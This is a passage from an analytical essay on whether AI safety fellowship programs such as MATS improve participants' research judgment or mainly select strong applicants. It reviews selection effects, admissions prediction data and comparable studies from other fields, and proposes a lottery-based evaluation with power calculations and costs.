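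| Correlation between application score and later career | Alumni who succeed | Rejected applicants who succeed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 24% | 9.2% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 8.5% | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 7.5% | 7.8 |

A correlation of 0.5 would be a good result for an admissions process, and it makes alumni 4.5 times as likely to succeed as rejected applicants. Anyone who compared the two groups without knowing about the lunches would probably conclude that the program works. The rejected group would include 161 successful people and the alumni only 39, but programs don't usually track the people they reject.

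MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. By the same arithmetic, if MATS admitted the top 5% of applicants and its admissions decisions had a correlation of 0.5 with whatever leads people into the field, selection alone could explain that figure only if 37% of rejected applicants also ended up there. The required share is 18% at a correlation of 0.7 and 56% at 0.3. Earlier cohorts were less selective, so the true shares would be somewhat higher. MATS has not published the share of its rejected applicants who now work in the field, so the 80% figure is compatible with the program having a large effect or none at all. The same calculation can't be done for research judgment, because no program has measured it in alumni or rejected applicants.

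### Filters before and after admission

Other filters raise the apparent success rate further. Suppose we spend a few years following the 100 participants in the example with a correlation of 0.5, where 39 were always going to succeed.

| Group | People | Will succeed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 100 | 39 | 39% |
| Finished the program | 95 | 38 | 40% |
| Took part in an extension | 70 | 34 | 49% |
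| Took part in an extension and answered the alumni survey | 35 | 21 | 60% |

In this version, a few struggling participants drop out, the extension attracts people with promising half-finished projects, and successful alumni are more willing to answer a survey. Even though no participant has learned anything, a report based on the last row would show a success rate seven times that of the rejected applicants.

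Some selection happens before anyone reads an application. In MATS's survey of its early alumni, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. The evaluator who audited 17 programs in 2026 argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway.

Selection also filters for persistence. *MATS fellow selection* found, in *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, that 15.2% of returning applicants to cohort 10.0 were on at least one stream's ranked list, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up about a quarter of the pool but 46% of those ranked (86 of 188).

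This pattern may arise because the people who apply again are mostly those who came close the first time. Or rejected applicants may improve a lot in a year without MATS, in which case some of the improvement that participants report might have happened without MATS too. The application form had no questions about which cohort people had applied to before or how far they had got, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

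### Have MATS cohorts become stronger?

According to one of its leaders, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first program with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Among applicants who completed every stage, the 2025 rate was about 7%. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for the later cohort 10.0, up from 1,184 for cohort 6.0. MATS made about 120 offers for cohort 10.0.

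The drop in the acceptance rate from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025 could nearly double participants' success rate even if the teaching stayed the same. The top 33% of a normally distributed pool average 1.1 standard deviations above the pool's mean, and the top 4.3% average 2.1. With a correlation of 0.5, as in the example, about 21% of participants would succeed at the 2022 acceptance rate and 40% at the 2025 rate.

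Treating a falling acceptance rate as a sign of greater selectivity assumes the applicant pool stayed the same, which it surely didn't. If a program has 1,000 applicants for 100 places and 1,000 more people apply who have no chance of getting in, its acceptance rate falls from 10% to 5% but it admits the same people.

The MATS leader gave the acceptance rates during an online argument about whether participants had improved, and said that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had consistently risen. A critic thought the typical participant had become steadily worse. He claimed that by the end of a program, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence, which the MATS leader disputed. The critic also saw the falling acceptance rate as a warning sign, because people competing for scarce places work harder to look like whatever the program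 selects for.

Someone who took part in both 4.0 and 8.0 thought quality had gone down slightly. In their experience, 4.0 had more very impressive people but also more very incompetent ones. Another commenter suggested that the early cohorts had a lower average but a wider spread, and so produced more people at the very top.

A later cohort can be larger and better on average than an early one, yet have fewer exceptional people. Suppose ability is normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3 in an early cohort of 60, and an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9 in a later cohort of 120. If exceptional means above 2.5, the expected number of exceptional people is 1.6 in the early cohort and 0.9 in the later one. For a program that hopes to produce a few founders of new research directions, the early cohort might be the better one.

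The mentor ratings in the May 2026 MATS analysis don't settle the argument. The average combined rating rose slightly in 7.0, fell back in 8.0 and rose again in 9.0, but it could hide the changes that the two sides disagree about. If ratings for domain skill rose by half a point while those for AI safety knowledge fell by half a point, the combined rating would not change. MATS could help by publishing the four averages separately for each cohort.

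Both sides agree that mentors increasingly choose participants mainly for their ability to execute research. The MATS leader considers this a strength and says that most of the technical mentors whom the critic respects think strategy and research taste can be learned on the job. If mentors do choose this way, admissions may select strongly for execution and only weakly for judgment. Selection would then explain much of alumni's success in getting jobs, but less of any good judgment they have.

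Streams select for different traits, though. One mentor said he had started choosing people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole program without producing anything. According to *MATS fellow selection*, interpretability streams weight mathematics and research skills heavily, while control and oversight streams value software engineering and soft skills. A selection effect estimated for MATS as a whole might therefore be wrong for most of its streams.

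### What applications predict

If selection explains most of alumni's success, one might expect the strongest applicants to become the strongest participants. The May 2026 MATS analysis tests this by predicting participants' combined mentor ratings from their application data. It uses each applicant's coding score, level of education and number of skills at each of three levels of experience. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, it also uses reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

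The result is an R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictors together account for. R² overstates how well the predictors work when there are many of them and few people, because even useless predictors match some of the random variation. With p useless predictors and n people, the expected R² is p/(n − 1). The adjusted R² corrects for this and averages about zero when the predictors are useless.

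| Cohort | People | Predictors | R² | Expected from useless predictors | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The analysis gives only the R² and the number of people; the last two columns are calculated from these using standard formulas. Only the result for 8.0 is clearly better than chance. In 7.0, the application data did no better than random numbers would have.

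*Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* is a useful check because it uses only the four reviewers' scores, on slightly different samples. Those scores had an R² of 0.16 in cohort 8.0 and 0.18 in cohort 9.0, with an adjusted R² of 0.12 in both. The adjusted figure is modest but more believable than 0.34. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between reviewers' assessments of an application and mentors' assessments months later.

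One of the four scores was for research independence. The analysis describes this score as a meaningful predictor in both cohorts but gives no separate figure for it. The result suggests that some of the qualities that impress mentors were visible before participants arrived.

Publication seems easier to predict at first. The same analysis reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for predicting which members of cohorts 6.0 to 9.0 would publish.

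| Cohort | People | Published | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.54 to 0.88 |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.88 |

These AUCs are in-sample, meaning that the writer tested each model on the same people used to build it. The writer warns that they are probably optimistic, but this understates the problem. An ordinary model with nine useless predictors, fitted to 87 people of whom 13 had published, would have an expected in-sample AUC of about 0.75, which is what the analysis found for 9.0. For 7.0, with five useless predictors, the expected AUC is about 0.78, slightly above the reported one.

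For 8.0 it would be about 0.90, well above the reported 0.78, so the writer may have used a method that limits overfitting. That would make the reported figures somewhat more impressive, but they remain weak evidence that applications predict publication.

An applicant's prior publication record was the strongest predictor in both MATS 8.0 and 9.0, and this is the most plausible part of the result. People who have already published know how to finish a paper, and some arrive with work under way. Counting their later papers as a product of MATS would credit the program for skills and work they brought with them.

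### Weak prediction is not evidence of strong training

If applications account for 12% or even 34% of the variation in mentor ratings, it doesn't follow that the program accounts for the rest. The May 2026 analysis comes close to making that inference when it attributes much of participants' performance to mentor fit, projects and other factors that arise after the application. Those factors probably do matter, but the low R² can't show that training affects the ratings.

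R² concerns differences between people who all took part in the program, so it would be the same whether MATS raised everyone's research judgment by the same amount or taught them nothing.

Selection explains the entire gap between alumni and rejected applicants in the program with the free lunches, but an analyst who studied only the participants could miss this. Application scores had a correlation of 0.5 with later careers among all 2,000 applicants. The 100 people admitted all had high scores, and the variance of their scores was only 14% of the variance in the whole pool. This range restriction lowers the correlation among them to 0.21 and R² to 0.04. The analyst would therefore find that application scores explain 4% of the differences in participants' careers and might credit the program with the other 96%.

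Several things could account for the unexplained variation in mentor ratings at MATS. A participant may get on unusually well with a mentor, or happen to choose a project whose first experiment works. Mentors differ in generosity and may give the same person a different score on another day. If ratings had a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect predictor of ability could explain only half of their variation. The coding test's failure to predict mentor ratings suggests that the application may also measure the wrong qualities.

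A much larger example comes from MD-PhD programs, which train doctors to become researchers, usually over about eight years. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) studied 4,659 alumni of 80 such programs. They tried to predict who would finish within eight years, choose a research-friendly specialty, work in a suitable institution such as a university, and spend at least half their time on research. Their predictors included undergraduate grades, admission test scores and the length of the gap between college and the program.

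They built each model on 70% of the people and tested it on the other 30%, which the MATS analysis did not do. None of the models predicted the outcomes usefully. Comparing only people in the top and bottom fifths of grades or test scores did not improve predictions of where alumni would work or how much research they would do.

A smaller dataset of 593 people from two medical schools included the admissions committees' overall scores, which took interviews into account. Those scores didn't help predict who would drop out or how many papers each person would publish. For the 255 people who had completed all their training, even the number of papers from their PhDs and the prestige of the journals didn't help predict where they would work.

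About 80% of the 4,659 alumni worked in suitable institutions. People who choose eight years of research training presumably want research careers, so the failed predictions don't show that training put them there. Brass and colleagues point out that they studied only admitted students, whose scores from the committees may have covered too narrow a range. They think the number and prestige of papers probably depend more on the mentor and the project. They also conclude that admissions committees succeed in finding committed people, because few students leave. So a selection process can work well overall even if its scores don't distinguish between the people it admits.

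The parallel is imperfect. Grades ranged widely, from 2.09 to 4.00, so range restriction is a less convincing explanation for grades than for the committees' scores. The outcomes also mostly measured the kind of career people had, not how well they made research decisions.

### Asking participants what would have happened

Programs have mostly tried to separate the effect of training from that of selection by asking participants what they would have done without the program, or by inferring it from their earlier plans. BlueDot Impact used this approach for the online alignment course that it says began in 2022. Of the 450 applicants, 342 received offers, so admissions were not very selective, but everyone who applied had already chosen to spend time on AI alignment.

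BlueDot estimated from application forms that 18 of the 342 participants were working on AI safety when they were accepted. About two years later, it counted 123 who were working on it roughly full-time, based on online profiles and a survey. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

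Using people's plans from before the course is better than relying entirely on their memories, and crediting the course with 20 people rather than 105 is cautious. At £440 per student, that choice raises the cost per credited person from about £1,400 to about £7,500.

But the estimate of 20 could be wrong in either direction. Someone without career plans who signs up for a course on AI alignment is clearly curious about it and might have found a job in the field anyway. Many career plans come to nothing, so some of the 85 who already had firm plans might have given up without the course. Without a comparison group, the number who entered the field because of the course could be close to zero or close to 105. Arb Research had the same problem when it assessed AI Safety Camp.

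Participants can be poor judges of a program's effect even when they answer honestly. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, used randomized experiments from three American employment programs to estimate how much each program had helped different kinds of participants. They then compared those estimates with participants' own opinions of whether the program had helped. In two programs, the estimates and opinions were essentially unrelated. In the third, they were modestly related, mainly among older participants, which the researchers think may be due to the wording of the question.

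In Smith, Whalley and Wilcox's *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, which covers one of the three programs, participants' opinions varied with how much help they had received, how well they were doing afterwards and how much their situation had changed since before the program. These are reasonable clues, but they can mislead. A MATS alumnus who had a demanding mentor, now has a good job and used to work in an unrelated field would probably credit MATS, even if they would have found the job anyway.

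Self-reports are most useful for facts that alumni are in a position to know, such as whether they had another offer, whether they had heard of alignment before the program, and who introduced them to their employer. If someone reports turning down a job at a bank to join MATS, that is decent evidence about career entry, especially if they still have the offer letter.

Research judgment is different because people can't observe the decisions they would have made with less training. For example, an alumna might drop a weak idea after a week. To know whether MATS improved that decision, she would have to know whether dropping the idea was right and whether she would have continued without MATS. She may feel that her judgment has improved when she has only become more confident or adopted her mentor's opinions. BlueDot's figures don't measure research judgment, since someone can work full-time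 on AI safety for years and choose projects badly.

### When selection is the point

A program's defenders can reply that finding good researchers is valuable even if the program teaches them nothing. One reader of the 2026 audit argued that the programs save employers from having to search for candidates, and the auditor agreed that this is a real service. In the earlier example, an employer hiring at random would need an average of ten hires to get one success from the applicants, but fewer than three from the alumni. Many respondents to MATS's 2025 alumni survey said the program had helped them by giving them a stronger resume or a mentor's reference, which is consistent with such a benefit.

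If screening were the only benefit, though, MATS could provide it much more cheaply by scoring the applications and sending employers a list of the best 100 people, without running a ten-week program. The longer program is justified as a screening device only if mentors learn something from working with participants that the applications didn't reveal. They probably do, since the applications explain so little of the variation in mentor ratings, but some of that variation is noise.

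MATS's staff also argue that selection can't be the whole explanation. They say that MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a job at a leading safety organization, so people who could get such a job immediately would presumably take it. If that is right, even the best participants needed something they didn't have when they applied. But it may have been a reference, an introduction or a few more months rather than better judgment. The auditor thinks the most impressive applicants have the most impact but also the best chance of succeeding without the program, so the program may make more difference to people who barely got in.

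Selection therefore supports the claim that MATS alumni are a good group to hire from. To support the same claim about hiring for independent work, MATS would also have to show that it selects for research judgment, either at admission or through what mentors learn later. The employers it interviewed doubted that mentors could learn enough, because they thought three-month projects were often too short to reveal independence.

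## What study could separate training from selection?

No alignment program has published a study comparing the research judgment of its participants with that of similar people who did not take part. Researchers in biology, physics, medicine and economics have made comparisons of this kind, but few of their studies measured anything close to judgment.

### Comparison groups in other fields

The boot camps that many American universities run for new PhD students resemble a short alignment course. Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training*, followed 294 life-science students at 53 institutions for two years. Forty-eight of them had attended a boot camp or a summer bridge program just before or just after their first year. These programs typically last between two days and eight weeks.

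The students submitted research proposals or reports they had written alone, one from before the PhD and one from each of the first two years. Two biologists scored each text without knowing who had written it. They looked at whether the student had framed a testable hypothesis, chosen suitable controls, considered other explanations for the data and recognized the limits of the design. These are mostly decisions, so the scores come closer to measuring judgment than a count of papers does, though a supervisor may have suggested some of the ideas.

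Across 115 comparisons of skills, publications and attachment to the research community, Feldon and colleagues found no reliable advantage for students who had attended. Chance alone would produce about six apparently significant differences. They found two, or four when they also adjusted for students' backgrounds and earlier research experience, and all favored students who had not attended.

Feldon and colleagues suggest that students, who usually praise boot camps, mistake a course's intensity for its effectiveness. They also cite evidence that PhD students improve little at experimental design and data analysis until they can use the literature well and frame a testable hypothesis, so boot camps may teach design and analysis too early. If alignment researchers develop in the same order, some newcomers might learn more from arguing about hypotheses than from another week of running experiments.

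The result is weaker evidence against short courses than it appears. With 48 students in one group and 246 in the other, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed one of 0.2 or 0.3. The students also weren't randomly assigned to boot camps.

In *When Do Workshops Work?*, Word (2017) objects that the boot camps had different aims, so averaging them could hide the successful ones. This is a reasonable objection, because only 26 of the 48 students had received training in data analysis. If that training improved their analysis by half a standard deviation and the other 22 gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.27 standard deviations, which the study would miss more than half the time. Word, who writes for an organization that teaches short coding workshops, adds that later PhD courses may have taught everyone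 the same skills. This is less of a problem in alignment, where people who miss a course may have no equivalent to take later.

A physics course gives more reason for optimism. Holmes, Wieman and Bonn (2015), in *Teaching critical thinking*, had about 130 first-year students repeatedly compare their measurements with one another or with a physical model, decide what the comparison meant and act on it. In one early experiment, students took two sets of measurements, planned how to improve them, discussed the plan with other groups and carried it out. The instructors gradually stopped prompting students to do this. By week 16, the students had the same instructions as the comparison group, the previous year's class of about 130.

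With the prompts gone, over half of the trained students still proposed or made changes to their methods, and they were 12 times as likely to do so as the comparison group. In week 17, both classes tested a model that was too simple to fit good data. More than three-quarters of the trained students noticed that the model disagreed with their data, nearly four times the share in the comparison group. About a third of the students took another laboratory course the following year, with different instructors and experiments. In that course, 40% of the trained students correctly explained why a model failed, compared with 10% of the others.

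Holmes and colleagues directly measured two parts of research judgment, deciding what to try next and interpreting results. The two classes did equally well on tests of physics concepts, so selection is unlikely to explain such large differences in judgment. But the classes were taught in different years, and other things may have changed between them. The comparison class also never learned to plot the gaps between data and model, and these plots make a poor fit easier to see.

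The students spent at most 51 hours in the laboratory over those 17 weeks, far less than the 400 hours of a MATS program. This supports the view that people can learn to question a result fairly quickly if they get many rounds of practice. It is weaker evidence about the rest of research judgment, because the instructors chose every problem and knew why each model failed, and students could repeat a measurement within the same three-hour session. An alignment researcher who doubts a result may need a week to check it and may never learn the right answer.

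Studies of research funding have dealt better with selection but measured only output. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used every application for these grants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. It compared applicants just above and just below the funding line, who should have been very similar. A grant led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase.

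*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* estimates that NIH fellowships raised the chance of winning an R01 grant by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points. It treats an R01 as a sign of an independent research career. The grant shows that reviewers trusted the researcher with a project, but not whether the researcher had become better at making decisions. More time and money could also explain the increase. The method carries over to alignment better than the results do, because the NIH fellows already had doctorates and worked in established fields. But the method needs many applicants near the funding cutoff, and alignment programs have far fewer applications than NIH received over two decades.

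### Four ways to create a comparison group

The most convincing design is a lottery. The program admits the applicants it is sure about, rejects those it doesn't want and draws names for the remaining places from a group it considers about equally good. It later gives the winners and losers of the draw the same tests. Only luck separates them, so any differences in talent or motivation between the two groups at the start are also due to luck and shrink as the groups grow. The main assumption is that losing the draw does not itself change people, for example by discouraging them from doing research at all. Nearly everyone in both groups also has to take the tests, or the winners and losers who take them may no longer be comparable.

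Economists have randomly assigned applicants to a career program in their own field, a mentoring workshop described in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010). Applicants either attended or served as controls. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) found that women given a place were more likely than the controls to stay in academia and to get tenure at one of the world's 50 highest-ranked institutions in economics.

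This is good evidence that the workshop helped their careers, which no survey of participants could have provided, but it doesn't show that their judgment improved. Ginther and Na found in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* that the workshop led to 1.6 more publications before tenure, but also to three more co-authors. They think information from mentors helped the women succeed. Advice about getting tenure could improve a career without changing how someone chooses a research question.

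Programs that refuse to hold a lottery can use the comparison that Jacob and Lefgren made at the funding cutoff. An analyst plots applicants' later results against their admission scores, fits one line to the people the program rejected and another to those it admitted, and measures the gap between the lines at the admission threshold. This assumes that nothing else changes suddenly at the threshold, that the lines match the true relationship between scores and results, and that staff did not adjust scores to get favored applicants over the threshold.

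A simple comparison of all admitted and rejected applicants is much less useful. *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* reports that 72% of the program's awardees later received NIH funding, compared with 58% of unsuccessful applicants. This 14-point gap could reflect selection, training or both. The analysis also left out people who had stopped doing this kind of research, although keeping people in research may be one of a program's main achievements. A student group found that people admitted to its selective introductory fellowship were more likely to take part in its other activities, but the relationship disappeared when the group accounted for application scores.

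The threshold design would be difficult to use at MATS because each stream ranks its own applicants. A composite score determines who reaches the final stage, but *MATS fellow selection* found that streams ranked almost none of the lowest-scoring applicants who reached it. Crossing that threshold therefore barely affects an applicant's chance of taking part. An analyst would instead have to use each applicant's distance from the last offer in their stream, but a stream that takes one or two people has very few applicants near that point.

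In a delayed-entry design, the program admits enough people for two cohorts and randomly decides who starts now and who starts in the next one. Both groups take the tests before the first cohort begins and again after it finishes, while the second group is still waiting. People in the second group have a good reason to keep responding because they have been promised a place.

This comparison is valid only if waiting doesn't change what people do. Someone with a guaranteed place in the autumn may put off learning over the summer, which would make the program look more effective than it is. Someone else may spend the summer reading their future mentor's papers, which would hide some of the effect. Once the second group has finished the program, there is also no untrained group left for comparison, so the study can't show whether the benefits last.

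A program can also admit participants as usual and randomly assign them to two curricula. For example, ARENA could have half the participants reproduce published results through exercises with known answers. The other half would get the same models and an open question, and would choose their own experiments. Both groups would have the same hours and teachers, and would take a coding test and a judgment test at the end.

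This design assumes that the two groups don't teach each other much, which is hard to ensure when they eat together and share an office. It can't measure the effect of the whole program, because everybody takes part. But teachers could act on the result immediately. If open-ended work improves judgment and barely reduces coding skill, ARENA could use more of it.

### How many people does a study need?

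The smallest difference that a study can reliably detect depends mainly on the number of people in each group. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 95% standard, it is approximately:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (from the 95% standard) and 0.84 (from the 80% chance).

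MATS made about 120 offers for cohort 10.0 and put about 63 other applicants on a waitlist. If MATS had chosen between them by lottery and everyone responded, the smallest detectable difference would be 2.8 × √(1/120 + 1/63), or 0.44 standard deviations. A gain of this size would move an average person ahead of 67% of the untrained group. If only 46% responded, as in MATS's 2024 alumni survey, the groups would shrink to about 55 and 29 people, and the smallest detectable difference would rise to 0.64 standard deviations.

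Rank rather than chance separated the waitlisted applicants from those admitted, though, so an analyst would have to separate the effect of admission from that of rank. This is difficult because everyone with a high rank was admitted. If all 183 people were evenly spread along one ranking and the effect of rank were linear, a threshold comparison would need about 3.1 times as many people, or roughly 570, to be as precise as a randomized comparison.

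Testing participants before the program reduces the number needed, because their first scores account for some of the differences between them. If first and later scores correlate at 0.6, the smallest detectable difference falls by a fifth (√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8). The table applies these calculations to several possible studies, with differences in standard deviations. The calculations assume that everyone responds unless otherwise noted.

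| Comparison | People in each group | Without a first test | With a first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS 10.0 offers and waitlist, if chance had decided | 120 and 63 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| The same with a 46% response rate | 55 and 29 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| MATS 10.0 offers and waitlist, adjusted for rank | 120 and 63 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Lottery for 40 places in one cohort | 40 and 40 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Lottery for 40 places in each of two cohorts | 80 and 80 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
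| Two curricula in one MATS cohort | 60 and 60 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Two curricula in one ARENA edition | 13 and 13 | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| Two curricula in six ARENA editions | 78 and 78 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

A single ARENA edition is too small. Six editions would take about two years at ARENA's recent pace, and the curricula would have to stay much the same throughout.

Imperfect tests make small effects even harder to find. The research-taste test has a reliability of about 0.78, so a true improvement of 0.50 standard deviations would appear as 0.44 (0.50 × √0.78). Career outcomes are less precise than the test. If about half of each group would work in alignment anyway, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations is a 22-percentage-point difference in the share who do.

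Nobody knows how much a ten-week program improves judgment. If the true gain is 0.2 standard deviations, none of the studies in the table would be likely to detect it. The results from Holmes and colleagues make larger gains plausible, but their students practiced a narrow set of decisions many times.

### A study MATS could run

The best compromise is a lottery for 40 places in each of two cohorts. Mentors would choose most of their participants as they do now. In streams that take several people, mentors would name two acceptable candidates for each of the last one or more places, and MATS would pick one of the two at random. Cohort 10.0 had a waitlist of 63 people, so there would probably be enough candidates, but persuading enough mentors could take a third cohort.

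| When | Lottery winners | Lottery losers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | Judgment test, coding test, proposal written without a mentor | The same |
| During the ten weeks | MATS, with a log of research decisions | Their own plans, with a short record of any research or training |
| At the end | New versions of both tests, proposal on a new topic | The same |
| Two years later | A third version of both tests, a third proposal, questions about their work | The same |

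The judgment test could combine a staged research problem, such as the sycophancy project, with forecasts of unpublished experiments. Everyone would take it under supervision with the same AI tools. The test would have three equally difficult versions so that people couldn't improve just by remembering the answers, and a random third of them would start with each version.

Participants would have one day to write each proposal, on an assigned topic. Two reviewers from outside MATS would score it without knowing who wrote it, when it was written, or whether the writer had won the draw. Two reviewers are enough because the study compares group averages, not individuals.

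For the log, participants would write down what they want to do next and why before each weekly meeting. Afterwards, the participant and mentor would separately record what they decided and whose idea it was. Only people with mentors can keep such a log, so it can't be used to compare winners with losers. But it would show whether mentors overrule fewer proposals in week nine than in week two. A drop could mean that participants were just learning to agree with their mentors, so outside researchers could review a sample of the disagreements without knowing which side the mentor had taken.

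Keeping the log might itself improve judgment, because it resembles an exercise Nanda advises, predicting what a mentor will recommend. MATS could test this by asking a random half of each cohort to keep a log. The comparison could cover all participants, including those who had not entered the lottery.

After two years, the researchers would ask who had chosen each person's current question and who could stop the project. They would also need nearly everyone to reply. Feldon and colleagues paid students $400 a year, and only 11 of 336 stopped responding or chose to leave the study over two years, so a higher response rate than MATS's 46% is possible.

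The researchers would publish their main outcome and analysis plan before the first draw. The main outcome should be the score on the judgment test at the end of the program, adjusted for the score on the first test. The researchers would analyze everyone in the group the draw assigned them to, including winners who turned down their place, because moving or dropping people after the draw would bring selection back into the study.

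### What would the results mean?

| Winners compared with losers | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| They improve more on the judgment test and the unaided proposals | Better research judgment |
| They improve more on the coding test or finish more papers, and any gain in judgment is too small to matter | Better execution only |
| They write better proposals but do no better on the judgment test | Possibly better judgment about problems, possibly better writing |
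| They get more alignment jobs but have similar test and proposal scores | Neither; MATS may have provided contacts and credentials |
| Both groups improve equally | Neither; practice, time or other training may explain the gains |

Researchers need to define "too small to matter" before the study starts. Suppose MATS decides that a gain of 0.3 standard deviations would be worthwhile. With 80 people in each group and a first test, an observed difference of zero would have a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.25. This would be reasonable evidence that MATS had not produced a worthwhile gain. An observed difference of 0.15 would have an interval from −0.10 to 0.40, which would leave the question open, so it would be wrong to report that result as proof that the program failed.

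If the winners lead after ten weeks but the losers have caught up by the two-year follow-up, MATS made people develop faster, which is close to its stated purpose. If the winners lead only at the follow-up, the cause may be the jobs and colleagues MATS helped them find. That would still be an effect of MATS, but it would not show that ten weeks of mentoring had taught judgment.

### Objections

MATS staff already object to a lottery because mentors volunteer their time and want the best participants. How much a lottery would lower participants' expected performance depends on which places are in the draw. Suppose 2,200 applicants form one ranking, and MATS draws 40 people from those ranked 81st to 160th instead of taking those ranked 81st to 120th. If application scores correlate at 0.5 with later performance, the expected performance of those 40 people falls by only 0.04 standard deviations.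 For a mentor with 20 applicants and one place, a coin toss between the top two would lower expected performance by about 0.12 standard deviations, which is a good reason to leave such mentors out of the lottery.

Human judgment is probably not precise enough to give near-equal applicants a strong complaint about losing a draw. When one senior researcher looked back at 60 junior AI safety researchers, earlier and later ratings of their promise differed by 0.05 points on average on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation of the change was 1.37. One of the two people who turned out strongest had initially seemed below average. MATS should still tell applicants about the draw before they apply and ask for their consent. A commenter on the 2026 audit suggested giving those who lose a certificate saying they had qualified, which would let them keep some of the benefit of being selected.

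Some losers will join other programs, which will shrink the measured difference. If 30% of them join one that works as well as MATS, a true effect of 0.50 will appear as 0.35, the smallest difference the study can reliably detect. Dropping these people from the analysis would be worse, because they are probably among the strongest losers and removing them would make MATS look more effective than it is. If they are kept, the study measures what MATS adds when applicants have other options, which is arguably what a funder needs to know.

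The study would be cheap compared with AI safety talent programs, which the auditor estimated have received at least $70 million. Paying 160 people $400 a year for two years would cost $128,000. Reviewing each of 480 proposals twice, at the $50 per review that Si and colleagues paid, would cost another $48,000. The total, $176,000, excludes staff time and test writing, which could easily double it.

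A stronger objection is that an answer in 2029 may be of little use if very capable AI arrives within a few years. But the main results don't depend on the two-year follow-up and would be ready soon after the second cohort finished. MATS could use them to decide how much freedom to give participants in the next cohort. A program that can't wait that long could start by comparing two curricula, which takes one cohort and doesn't require anyone to give up a place.

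Programs might also teach to the test. If participants know they get credit for asking whether a probe responds to something else, mentors can drill them to ask it every time. Coaching would favor the winners, while taking the test repeatedly doesn't, because the losers take it too. People outside MATS should therefore write the questions and keep them secret.

The study should also include decisions that the program doesn't specifically train. In the physics course, Holmes and colleagues had graded the trained students on acting on comparisons, mainly by improving their measurements, so the students' later changes of method could have been a habit. But the instructors had never explicitly prompted them to identify or explain a flaw in a model. In week 2, many still tried to improve their data to better match a model that was wrong. By week 17, more than half could explain what was wrong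 with the model.
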